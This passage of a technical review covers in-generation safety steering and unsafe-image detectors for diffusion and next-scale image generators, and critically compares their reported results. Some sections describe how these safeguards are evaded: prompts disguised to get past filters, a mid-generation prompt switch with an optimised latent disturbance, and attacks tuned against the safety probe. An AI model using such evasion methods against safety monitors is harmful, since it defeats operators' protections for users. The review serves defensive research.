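On 931 prompts likely to produce sexual images, detections of exposed body parts fell from 1,042 to 182. These counts include armpits and bellies, but detections of female breasts and genitals also fell, from 285 to 34. The detector still flagged about 10% of the images. On ordinary captions, the FID was 2.91, the lowest (best) of the methods tested, and the score for how well images matched their prompts fell only from 30.77 to 30.68. The method that removed the next most nudity left 296 detections and had an FID of 6.41.

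These figures can't be compared directly with those of Jiang and colleagues. Both teams tested the larger model, Infinity-8B, with the same detector, but the unmodified model produced 1,067 detections in one study and only 211 in the other, which used about five times as many prompts.

Image quality fell little, largely because Wang and colleagues applied the guidance only at selected positions. When they applied it at every position, the share of flagged images fell further, from 10% to under 4%, but the FID rose from 2.91 to 73. The selected positions only roughly matched the unsafe region that a person had marked, with an overlap of about 0.5 in a check on four images.

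The evidence for guiding only the middle scales is stronger for the upper limit than for the lower one. Wang and colleagues varied the last guided scale and found little benefit in going beyond the eighth to tenth. *FasterVAR* similarly found that the prompt stopped affecting the image's overall meaning at about the same scale. Stopping after the eighth also added only 9% to the time per image, instead of 35%. But Wang and colleagues didn't vary the first guided scale in the same way, so they have only an argument for leaving the first two unguided. Jiang and colleagues intervened at those two scales and kept the background intact in their controlled test, so early edits may be less harmful than Wang and colleagues assume, provided they are precise.

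Wang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the scores the network outputs at each scale. The probes separated safe from unsafe generations best at early scales, whereas the visible draft becomes easier to judge as it sharpens. Later maps encode only what the earlier ones left out, so their scores hold less information about the subject. A monitor for a next-scale model should therefore not rely on the newest map alone, though some of the accuracy at early scales may come from the prompt.

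### When safety directions cancel out

Operators can reduce unwanted content in the images a diffusion model generates by extending guidance. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a widely used method, makes an additional noise prediction at each step, using words for harmful content instead of the prompt. The difference between this prediction and the others gives a safety direction, which the program uses to steer the image away from the harm. Operators usually want to protect against many harms at once, so they put all the harmful words into one list.

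An experiment in *When Safety Collides* shows the drawback of this convenience. It used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SLD on 500 prompts for sexual images and 500 for violent ones.

| Guidance against | Harmful images from sexual prompts | Harmful images from violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content only | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence only | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% |
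| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Guidance against sexual content alone almost eliminated harmful images from sexual prompts. Adding the other six categories brought most of them back.

The paper's explanation is that the safety directions for different harms point different ways and partly cancel when combined. Suppose two directions have equal length and the program averages them. If they are at right angles, each keeps half its original push. At 120 degrees each keeps a quarter, and if they are opposite they cancel completely. To measure the loss in practice, the paper compares the combined direction $g_{\text{all}}$ with the direction $g_k$ for each category:

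$$R_k = \frac{g_{\text{all}} \cdot g_k}{\lVert g_{\text{all}}\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

This value is 1 if the combined direction fully agrees with the category, 0 if nothing of the category remains, and negative if the combined direction works against it. The values differed between categories and changed during generation, and sexual content was among the categories that lost the most.

A long list might also weaken guidance because each harm gets a smaller share of the words. That can't be the whole explanation, because on sexual prompts a list of 42 words left 25.8% harmful images, while the standard list of 20 left 48.8%. The loss was smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, where guidance against sexual content alone left 7.8% harmful images and guidance against all categories left 18.2%.

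The proposed remedy is a form of detect-and-guide steering, in which a program adjusts the guidance according to what it reads from the unfinished generation. At every step, it computes a safety direction for each category of harm, finds the category the prompt is pushing towards most strongly, and steers only against that one. On a large set of harmful prompts, 13.3% of the resulting images were harmful, compared with 27.4% with ordinary SLD and 59.5% without protection. Image quality was no worse than with SLD, with an FID of 52.3 against 53.3. The match with the prompt was about the same as with SLD, at 29.3, down from 31.5 without protection. The method needs more computation because the network must make a separate prediction for each category at every step.

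This method estimates which harm is most likely, but not whether the image is becoming harmful. Its estimate also depends heavily on the prompt, because it compares each harm with the direction in which the prompt pushes the noise prediction.

### A policy that watches the draft

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) leave the image generator unchanged and train a small additional network, called a policy, to decide from the draft how strongly to intervene. During reinforcement learning, the policy tries different strengths and receives a numerical reward for good results.

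The policy acts at every fifth step of 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, and at every fourth step of 28 in Stable Diffusion 3. At each check, a safety probe takes the clean estimate of the latent and scores how unsafe the draft looks. Han and Lee trained the probe to reproduce the scores that two existing image classifiers gave to decoded drafts from 5,000 generations. The probe is much faster than the classifiers because it doesn't need to decode the latent. The policy also receives simple statistics about the noisy state and the predicted noise, and keeps a memory of earlier checks.

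Its output is a single number $a$ between 0 and 1, which changes the predicted noise $\epsilon$ to

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon - \kappa\,a\,d$$

Here $\kappa$ is a fixed scale and $d$ is an unsafe direction. To build $d$, the program compares how the user's prompt and a description of unsafe content each shift the noise prediction. It keeps only the components that both shift the same way, and for each one takes the smaller of the two shifts. This limits the correction to what the prompt contributes towards unsafe content.

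The reward rises when the safety score improves between checks and falls when the policy intervenes strongly or takes the image far from its original course. The policy gets a further reward at the end for an image that is attractive, safe and faithful to the prompt.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy reduced the share of unsafe images from 41% to 21% for ordinary harmful prompts and from 49% to 17% for prompts designed to evade filters. SAFREE, a competing method that removes harmful meaning from the prompt's internal representation, reduced these shares to 21% and 20%. Reading the draft therefore worked no better than editing the prompt for ordinary harmful prompts in this model. It had a clearer advantage for prompts designed to evade filters, especially in Stable Diffusion 3, where the policy left 19% of images unsafe and SAFREE left 23%.

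Image quality fell moderately. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8, compared with 17.1 for SAFREE and 18.8 for the strongest setting of SLD. The match with the prompt fell from 0.33 to 0.30. Without the final reward, the policy was almost as safe but the FID was 18.4, so that reward seems to prevent most of the loss in quality.

A policy rewarded for lowering a detector's score may learn to do so without making images safer. Han and Lee therefore repeated the evaluation with a classifier not used in training and got similar results, with unsafe images falling from 43% to 20%. The probe also agreed with the two classifiers it was trained to imitate nearly as well on drafts the policy had altered as on unaltered ones (AUROC 0.94 against 0.96). These figures measure agreement on the same draft, not how well the probe predicts the finished image, and the probe shares any blind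 spots the two classifiers have. Drafts closely resembled the finished images, with a similarity above 0.90, only from about 70% of the way through generation.

Han and Lee also tested how late unsafe content can enter an image, and how late the policy can remove it. They began generation with a harmless prompt. Partway through, they switched to a sexual prompt for the same scene and added a small disturbance to the noisy state, chosen to make the image as unsafe as possible.

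| Progress at the switch | Unsafe images, no protection | Strongest SLD setting | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 58% | 33% |
| 70% | 65% | 61% | 48% |

When the switch came at 30% progress, the policy limited the rate to 28%. The policy was less effective when the switch came later because fewer steps remained for a correction to take effect.

Without protection, the attack at 70% progress turned most of the harmless images into unsafe ones, although Tinaz and colleagues could no longer reliably move an object in a similar model at that point. The two results are compatible because the replacement prompt kept the person, the pose and the scene, and changed only whether the person was clothed. A draft that looks safe at 70% therefore doesn't guarantee a safe image if someone can tamper with the remaining steps.

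More frequent checks reduce the share of unsafe images but take more time. With a check at every step, 17% of the images in the standard test were unsafe, and each image took 4.35 seconds. With a check every fifth step, 21% were unsafe, and each took 2.05 seconds. With a check every sixth step, the unsafe share rose to 34%. Han and Lee believe that unsafe content then has too long to build up between checks. However, the increase is surprisingly large for one more step between checks, and a policy might also do worse at an interval it wasn't trained for.

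An attacker who knows about the probe can weaken it further. When Han and Lee optimised the disturbance against the probe and the policy together, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.83 and 35% of the images were unsafe. The policy can adjust only the strength of a single correction, which Han and Lee acknowledge may not be enough for a prompt that combines several harms. If the safety directions for those harms conflict, no strength will remove all the harms.

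## Detector studies: classifying unsafe images before they are finished

An operator who only wants to block unsafe images can predict early that an image will be unsafe and stop the generation, without needing a way to correct it. Since 2025, several research groups have built detectors for making this prediction. Some classify the noise that the network predicts, others its activations, and others a picture or latent computed from the draft.

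The detectors also differ in how researchers labelled the training data. Some researchers label every image generated from a set of risky prompts as unsafe. Others have a person or a vision program judge each finished image. Only the second method trains a detector to recognize when a risky prompt is about to produce a harmless image.

### Reading the predicted noise

The simplest of these detectors is In-Generation Detection (IGD), which Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. At one chosen step, IGD flattens the network's predicted noise into a long list of numbers and passes the list to a five-layer classifier. Early in generation, most of those numbers reproduce the random starting noise, so the classifier has to pick out a faint pattern.

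The training data consisted of 1,400 captions of everyday photographs and 1,400 prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The I2P prompts covered seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. All labels came from the prompts.

IGD uses the noise at "timestep 5" of a 50-step run, which is 10% of the way through if steps are counted from the start. The paper's discussion implies this numbering, since it describes step 50 as late and step 5 as early enough to intervene before the image has taken shape. The paper's formulas use the opposite convention, counting time down towards the finished image, which would put step 5 close to the end.

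At that point, IGD's accuracy was 91.0% on a test set of 647 I2P prompts and 647 captions. It was 93.9% on a second test set, made up mostly of sexual prompts disguised to get past filters, although IGD's training data included no disguised prompts. The headline accuracy of 92.45% is the average of the two.

The false-alarm rates are less certain because they vary widely with samples this small. With the threshold set to catch 95% of risky prompts, IGD wrongly flagged 26% of the captions in the first test and 7% in the second. This drop doesn't show that disguised prompts are easier to detect, because the rate also fell for undisguised sexual prompts from I2P, from 26% with 100 prompts in the first test to 6% with 200 in the second.

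Yang and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier at other steps:

| Progress | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 84% | 81% | 84% | 84% | 85% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| False alarms when catching 95% | 26% | 35% | 54% | 42% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 26% | 25% | 21% |

The classifier's accuracy starts high, drops until generation is 30% complete, and then recovers. If the classifier relied only on the emerging image, its accuracy should rise throughout, so the high starting point suggests another source of information, most likely the prompt's direct effect on the predictions. A classifier that used all the steps together was right 97% of the time, so different steps seem to hold partly different information, but an operator would have to wait until the end of generation to use this classifier.

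The evidence for using five layers is weak. A three-layer version was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.965, slightly above the five-layer version's 0.955. It ranked the generations slightly better, and its accuracy was low because its threshold was in the wrong place. A misplaced threshold does not explain the dip in accuracy in the middle of generation, because the AUROC dips there too.

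### Matching image regions to kinds of harm

Prompt labels are a poor guide to what an image will show. For *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) generated ten images from each I2P prompt. While 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, only 32% of the images were unsafe. Many of the training examples labeled unsafe for IGD were therefore probably safe.

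Liu and colleagues therefore built a dataset with image labels. It contains 76,400 images, generated from 7,640 prompts with ten different starting noises each. A vision-language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified every image against seven categories of harm, with an OpenAI moderation model as a second check. The researchers checked about a tenth of the labels by hand, mainly where the two models disagreed. In total, 54% of the images were unsafe. In one example, a suggestive prompt produced a harmless close-up of hands from one starting noise and an image labelled sexual from another.

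Their detector, Wukong, reuses the generator's own cross-attention. It replaces the prompt with one word for each category of harm and measures how well each image region matches each word:

$$F = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$Q$ represents the seven category words, $K$ represents the image regions partway through generation, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in both. $Q$ and $K$ use the generator's existing weights. $V$ also represents the regions, but uses newly trained weights. Each row of $F$ is an average over the image regions in which those that match one category count most. A small network turns each row into a probability, and Wukong flags the image if any of the seven probabilities exceeds 0.5.

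The main experiments used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and ran the check at step 10, which is 20% of the way through a typical 50-step run. Wukong's AUROC was 0.95 on new prompts from the team's own dataset, 0.94 on a second collection and 0.88 on I2P. IGD scored higher on I2P, at 0.955, but its task was easier because it only had to distinguish I2P prompts from photo captions. On three sets of disguised prompts, Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92. The drop from 0.95 to 0.83 is substantial, although Liu and colleagues call the loss minimal.

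Training the detector on only "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead of the category labels lowered its AUROC on the team's own dataset from 0.95 to 0.89. Replacing the attention with a plain average over all regions lowered it to 0.87.

Wukong's AUROC was already above 0.7 at the first step and peaked within the first ten. Liu and colleagues argue that the earliest steps fix the content. They used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step only, then switched to one about a dog on the grass, and the finished image still contained blood. That is a single example, and it is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which a label supplied only between 30% and 80% of the way through generation still produced a recognisable dog.

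### FlowGuard: a small, blurred picture of the draft

Wukong depends on the weights of one generator, so a company that runs ten generators would need ten detectors. A shared detector can't use the latents directly, because their shape and meaning differ between generators. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by first turning every latent into the same kind of small picture. The method has three parts.

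The first part is a fast replacement for the decoder. The usual decoder is a large neural network, whereas FlowGuard computes each pixel as a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent $z_t$:

$$\hat{x}_t = W z_t + b$$

For each generator, the program fits the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ to match the real decoder's output as closely as possible. The output is 128 pixels wide, with washed-out edges and slightly wrong colours, but the subject remains recognisable. As few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures were enough to fit the map, though the experiments used 2,000 per generator. The smallest map needs only 12 weights because it computes three colour values from four latent values with the same formula everywhere in the image.

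FlowGuard decodes the noisy state rather than the clean estimate, and here the simple map has an advantage. Putting the mixing formula for a noisy latent into the map gives

$$\hat{x}_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,W z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,W\epsilon + b$$

The picture is therefore a faded version of the clean one with noise added. The usual decoder would mix the faded image and the noise together, because its output is not a simple sum of the two.

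The second part removes much of that noise with a low-pass filter, which deletes every wave above a cutoff frequency of 0.2. If 0.2 means a fifth of the spectrum's full width, the filter keeps most of the image's power but only about 13% of the frequencies, and so about 13% of any noise spread evenly across them. It also removes stripes narrower than about 2% of the picture's width, so it would erase a small badge on a sleeve but keep a reclining figure.

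The third part is the classifier, a vision transformer that had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues trained it on easy drafts first and then on harder ones, an approach known as curriculum learning:

| Training stage | Steps used (of 50) | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 49 | 60–98% |
| 2 | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 50–90% |
| 3 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 40–80% |
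| 4 | 20, 22, 24, 27, 30 | 40–60% |

Each draft is given the label of its finished image. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, labelled about 23,000 generations for training, and people labelled the test set. Training penalises wrong verdicts and adds a small penalty when the classifier's scores for two drafts of the same image differ. This makes the verdicts steadier, but a larger penalty could make early scores overconfident, because an ideal monitor should be less certain about early drafts.

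The main test took place at step 20, when generation was 40% complete. The team had trained the detector on images from five of the nine generators. For the other four, they fitted only the map from latent to picture, and fitting it requires no safety labels.

| Generator | Seen in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Flux1 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
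| PixArt | Yes | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Flux2 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Z-Image | No | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| SDXL | No | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

On two of the four unseen generators, FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images. Its good score on Qwen-Image is less impressive because 71% of the test images were unsafe. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.83 there, compared with 0.67 for SDXL, where half the images were unsafe.

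Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard improves F1 by over 30% compared with three existing detectors, but they tested those detectors on noisy images without retraining them. One detector flagged every image from every generator, and another flagged none from PixArt or Flux2. The comparison confirms that classifiers for finished images fail on noisy drafts, but it doesn't show that FlowGuard's design is better than that of another classifier trained on the same drafts.

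Some of the published scores for these baselines are also inconsistent. On Stable Diffusion 3, a general vision-language model is reported to have caught every unsafe image with a precision of 0.02. Half of the test images were unsafe, so even flagging every image would give a precision of 0.5. For PixArt, the three baselines' scores imply three different shares of unsafe images (45%, 50% and 55%). FlowGuard's own scores mostly fit the test set described in the paper, but those for Flux1 and Z-Image imply that about 44% of the images were unsafe, while the paper lists about 56%.

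FlowGuard's accuracy rises throughout generation, with its average F1 increasing from about 0.75 at step 10 to 0.95 at step 49. The earliest drafts tested were noisier than any in the training data, so training on similarly noisy drafts might raise the score at early steps.

To test the value of the training order, Yang and colleagues compared the full detector with one trained at a fixed noise level. The simpler version's F1 peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 at step 49, where the image is almost clean. It did worse on clearer pictures because its training had fitted it to a certain amount of noise. The result shows that a detector should train on many noise levels, but it is little evidence that their order matters. Testing that would have required training another version on the same drafts in random order.

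The low-pass filter improved detection. A cutoff of 0.2 worked better than 0.1, which removes more noise but also more of the subject. The ideal cutoff should rise as generation progresses, because coarse structure forms before fine detail, so a fixed cutoff is a compromise. The filter would not help on a generator that used the equal noising of Falck and colleagues.

### Reading the clean estimate

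A detector can use the clean estimate instead of filtering the noisy state. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a larger safety system from Alibaba, which also screens prompts and edits risky ones. Its detector classifies the estimated latent directly, without decoding it.

The detector is a standard image-recognition network, ConvNeXt, with a new first layer that accepts latents instead of colours. Its original training on photographs doesn't suit this input, so the team retrained it in two phases. In the first, they trained the new network to produce the same features from a photograph's latent as a frozen copy of the original network produced from the photograph itself. This phase needs no safety labels or image generation. In the second, they trained the new network on clean estimates from up to 50,000 labelled generations.

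The first phase reduces the need for labelled data. On Z-Image-Turbo, one of the five generators, the detector reached an F1 of 90.2% with 5,000 labelled examples, while a version without the first phase reached 90.3% with 20,000. With 50,000 examples, the first phase improved F1 by at most one percentage point on any generator.

The detector screens for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. A vision-language model labelled the finished images. Its labels were over 98% accurate in a manual check of about 1,000 of these images.

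Unlike the other studies, *InGuard* compares its draft detector with a classifier of the same type trained in the same way on finished images. The next table shows how far the draft detector fell short of that classifier.

| Generator | Progress at the check | Loss in F1 (percentage points) | False alarms, draft | False alarms, finished image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 44% | 0.26 | 9.4% | 8.8% |
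| InternVL-U | 45% | 1.71 | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 50% | 0.38 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 50% | 0.83 | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 50% | 0.90 | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Waiting for the finished image would therefore improve the classification only slightly. This is the strongest evidence so far that a draft can be as informative as the finished picture by the halfway point, at least for these three kinds of content. Naked bodies, blood and cartoon characters usually fill a large part of the picture or have distinctive colours. The labels also count borderline sexual images and violence without visible blood as safe, which removes some of the cases that depend on detail.

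These generators take only 9 to 20 steps, so their halfway drafts may not be comparable with those from a 50-step run. In an example from Z-Image-Turbo, the decoded estimate of the clean image showed a recognisable scene after three of nine steps, while the noisy state still looked like static. The detector was informative even at the first step, and its F1 generally rose early in generation.

The detector had higher false-alarm rates when tested alone than the complete system, which disturbed only 2.6–4.5% of harmless requests even though it runs this detector on every request that reaches generation. The two tests presumably used different selections of harmless requests, so the false-alarm rates should be treated with some caution.

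### Comparing activations with and without the prompt

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the difference between the two runs that guidance requires, with and without the prompt, as an oversight signal. Their detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), takes the activations of one middle layer, $H_t^{p}$ with the prompt and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ without it, and subtracts them:

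$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

A layer has many channels, each with one value for every position in the image. CSTI reduces each channel of $D_t$ to two numbers: the mean over all positions and the root mean square, which measures the typical size of the values regardless of sign. If the prompt raises a channel by 1 in half of the image and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 1. Neither number shows where in the image the changes occur. CSTI caught 94.5% of risky prompts with both numbers, 86% with the mean alone and 83% with the root mean square alone.

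CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, compresses them to 128 values and uses their weighted sum as the risk score. This linear classifier performed better on average than more complicated ones. Each generator and each type of harm needs its own detector, but training one took only 144 examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones.

Li and colleagues also ran IGD and Wukong on the same prompts. The next table gives the share of risky prompts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, averaged over nudity and violence.

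| Generator | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 91% | 84% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| SDXL | 84% | 80% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 76% | 78% | 92% |
| Z-Image | 80% | 76% | 96% |

Many of the prompts were disguised. Across 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection, CSTI caught between 78% and 100%, and it did best in 37 of them. IGD and Wukong did worst on the last two generators, which are diffusion transformers. Wukong's designers built it for the older type of network, so its scores on these two generators depend on how well Li and colleagues adapted it.

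The benchmark also favours detectors that recognise risky prompts. Li and colleagues want to stop such prompts whether or not they produce an unsafe image. A detector like Wukong, trained on image labels, could lose points for correctly predicting that a risky prompt will produce a harmless picture.

CSTI also works at a single step. At 10% progress, it caught 88% of the nudity prompts and 85% of the violence prompts, again with 5% false alarms. At 30% progress, it caught an average of 92% across the two categories, and combining the three steps raised the average to 94.5%.

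These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same 300 harmless prompts they used to measure false alarms, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. When Li and colleagues set thresholds on a separate set of 200 harmless prompts, aiming for at most 7.5% false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 15.9% for the detector that read only step 5, 10.4% for the one that read only step 15, and 4.2% for the one that combined all three steps. Adding a second and third reading therefore helped more with false alarms than with missed cases.

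Harmless prompts that resemble risky ones are harder to classify. Of 1,600 such prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, while IGD wrongly flagged about 16% and Wukong 18–20%. All three detectors had first been trained on 200 prompts of this kind, so an operator who skips that step should expect more false alarms.

### How accuracy changes with progress

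No two of these studies measured accuracy in quite the same way, so the shapes of their curves are more comparable than the scores.

| Detector | Input | Labels | Accuracy as generation proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Prompt | High at 10%, lowest at 30%, then rising to the end |
| Wukong | Activations | Finished image | Better than chance at the first step, best by about 20% |
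| FlowGuard | Filtered picture of the noisy state | Finished image | Rising throughout, from an F1 of about 0.75 to 0.95 |
| InGuard | Clean estimate | Finished image | Rising early, within 2 points of a finished-image classifier by 44–50% |
| CSTI | Activations with and without the prompt | Prompt | Already high at 10%, slightly higher at 30% |

FlowGuard and InGuard, which read the draft as an image, become more accurate as the image emerges. Detectors that read the network's predictions or activations can do well almost from the start. In an extreme case, *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) classified concepts in a diffusion transformer from the outputs of its attention heads, the units that exchange information between positions and words. Accuracy declined after the first step, where it was close to 100% even though the image was still pure noise. The concept can only have come from the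 prompt at that point. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the network interacts with the text more explicitly early on.

High accuracy at 5% or 10% progress is therefore weak evidence that anyone can already read the image. Detectors trained on image labels provide better evidence, which suggests that the image becomes readable later. FlowGuard averaged an F1 of 0.85 across the nine generators at 40% progress, and InGuard nearly matched a finished-image classifier at 44–50%. Wukong is the exception because it peaked by about 20%, but its test used one starting noise per prompt, so we can't tell how much of that early accuracy came from the prompt. Han and Lee's policy also uses the clean estimate, and they gave later checks more weight in its reward.

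The right time to check an image also depends on the type of harm. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) argues that early clean estimates show enough of the layout to detect unsafe content, even though they lack fine detail. But in *TIDIER* (2026), which deals with hateful images, the detector could hardly tell harmful prompts from prompts with a safe context until near the end, and it worked best at steps 46 and 47 of 50. Nudity is usually visible in the broad shapes of a picture, whereas hatefulness may depend on a small symbol or on how several elements combine.

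At step 46 of 50, or 92% progress, an operator can no longer change much by editing the draft. When *TIDIER* detects harm at this step, it returns to the state at step 18, or 36% progress, and generates the rest again. Rewinding alone lowered the average harm score from 0.86 to 0.62. The score fell to 0.24 when the program also inserted neutral content in the regions linked to the harmful concept and repeated the correction. A late warning can thus still be useful if the operator has saved an earlier draft, but each correction means running 28 steps again before the next check.

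## Comparing checks: the prompt, the unfinished image and the finished image

Operators can check for unsafe content without inspecting a draft. A prompt filter runs before generation starts, and an image classifier can examine the finished picture before the user sees it. A check during generation is worth adding only if it reveals more about the image than the prompt does, or saves enough time and computation compared with checking the finished picture.

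### Reading the prompt through the draft

A detector can score well without learning anything from the draft, because the prompt influences the generator's predictions at every step. IGD is the clearest example. Yang and colleagues trained it to tell I2P prompts from photo captions. Prompts for image generators often contain artists' names and style terms that photo captions lack, so a classifier could separate the two collections by writing style, or by the effect of that style on the predicted noise, rather than by safety.

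In one experiment, a version of IGD sorted examples into seven kinds of harm plus harmless captions. It recognised 94% of the captions but no more than 67% of any kind of harm. It was therefore much better at telling the two collections apart than at distinguishing between harms, although the harms also overlap in meaning.

Style can't be the whole explanation. Earlier researchers had chosen a set of toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan partly because their sentence structure resembled that of the captions, and IGD was still right 90% of the time in a test with these prompts. But Detoxify, a filter that reads only the prompt, was right 99.7% of the time in the same test, so an operator would not have needed the draft.

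The comparison with prompt filters also makes IGD look better than it is. On disguised prompts, IGD's accuracy was 94%, while GuardT2I, which translates the prompt's internal representation back into words, reached 65%. But their AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were 0.98 and 0.97, so most of the difference in accuracy came from GuardT2I's threshold. A text classifier trained on the same 2,800 prompts as IGD would be a fairer baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

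Li and colleagues found a larger gap when they set every detector to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. Three prompt filters caught 25–43% of risky prompts on average, and CSTI caught 92–96%. But their benchmark scores detectors on recognising risky prompts, so CSTI is best understood as a very good prompt filter that runs during generation.

Some of that advantage may be available before generation starts. The prompt classifier in *InGuard* reads the output of the generator's own text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors. This classifier wrongly flagged 4–7% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% and 13% for classifiers built on two separate language models.

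Labels based on prompts also poorly predict what newer generators produce. When Alibaba's team ran I2P's sexual prompts through five recent models, only 3–16% of the images were pornographic.

FlowGuard has a better design in this respect, because its developers labelled each generation by its finished image and the detector never receives the prompt. But they made only one image per prompt with each generator, so the safe and unsafe images still came from different prompts. One safe prompt describes a panda in a leather jacket playing an electric guitar, and one unsafe prompt describes a close-up of two people kissing. FlowGuard can separate such images by their subject, which an operator could have read in the prompt.

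### One prompt, many starting noises

Researchers would have to hold the prompt constant to find out what the draft adds. They would choose prompts that produce both safe and unsafe images, generate many images from each using different starting noise, and label every finished image. Then they would compute the AUROC separately for each prompt. A detector that responds only to the prompt would average 0.5, and a good classifier of finished images would show how high a score is achievable. The test prompts would have to be new to the detector, which could otherwise have memorised their typical outcomes.

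Prompts that can produce both safe and unsafe images are easy to find. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied how unsafe training images affect a generator's output. They generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, using a model trained only on images that their safety classifier had passed. The prompts came from a collection designed mainly to provoke unsafe content. None of the images was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, and all of them were unsafe for 2%. For 40%, some images were unsafe and others weren't, depending on the starting noise.

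Of all the images, 15.6% were unsafe. Prompts that always produced unsafe images account for only about 2 of those percentage points, so nearly nine in ten unsafe images came from prompts that also produced safe ones. A filter that blocked every prompt that could produce an unsafe image would have refused about 42% of the requests, and almost two thirds of the images it prevented would have been safe. A check that uses the draft itself, and not just the prompt, could avoid many of these refusals.

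The same figures show how much an ordinary benchmark can flatter a detector. Suppose a detector only sorts prompts into those that never, sometimes or always produce unsafe images, and ignores the draft. About 13% of the unsafe images come from the "always" group and 87% from the "sometimes" group. Of the safe images, 68% come from the "never" group and 32% from the "sometimes" group. If ties count as half, the detector's AUROC over all the images is

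$$0.13 \times 1 + 0.87 \times \left(0.68 + \frac{0.32}{2}\right) \approx 0.86$$

A detector that gets no information from the draft could still score in the high eighties on a benchmark, even though its AUROC among images from any single prompt would be 0.5.

Some of the variation between starting noises may come from the automatic judge, which could give different labels to two similar borderline images. People would need to check the labels in such an experiment.

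Researchers already generate the kind of data this control requires. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes a test of seven models with 1,184 prompts. Each model made ten images per prompt, and a moderation program labelled every image. Liu and colleagues' dataset for Wukong also has ten images per prompt. But no published study seems to apply this control to a detector of unsafe images. The closest tests are by Guo and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, who found some benefit in choosing among several drafts made from the same prompt, but they were predicting quality rather than safety.

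### When unsafe requests are rare

Even a detector that does read the draft will raise many false alarms if few requests are unsafe. For example, in a test on Stable Diffusion 3 with 200 safe and 200 unsafe images, FlowGuard had a recall of 0.884 and a precision of 0.917 at step 20 of 50. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16 of the safe images, a false-alarm rate of 8%.

Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that would produce an unsafe image, $r$ the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $c$ the progress at the check. If the operator stops every flagged generation, the share of stopped images that really are unsafe is

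$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

and the share of all generation steps saved is

$$S = (1-c)\,\big[\pi r + (1-\pi) f\big]$$

If 1% of 100,000 requests were unsafe, FlowGuard would stop 884 unsafe images and 7,920 harmless ones, so only about 10% of the stopped images would be unsafe. Each stop would save 30 steps, or about 5% of all steps in total, but about 90% of that saving would come from stopping harmless images.

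| Unsafe requests | Stopped images that are really unsafe | Steps saved in total | Steps saved on unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 92% | 28.9% | 26.5% |

Even a perfect detector would not save much more on unsafe images. If 1% of requests are unsafe, running it at this point in the process could save at most 0.6% of the steps.

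The total saving may also disappear if users try again. If each of the 7,920 people whose harmless image was stopped makes one more attempt, and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the new attempts would take about 377,000 steps. The stops saved only 264,000 steps, so the operator would do more work than without the check.

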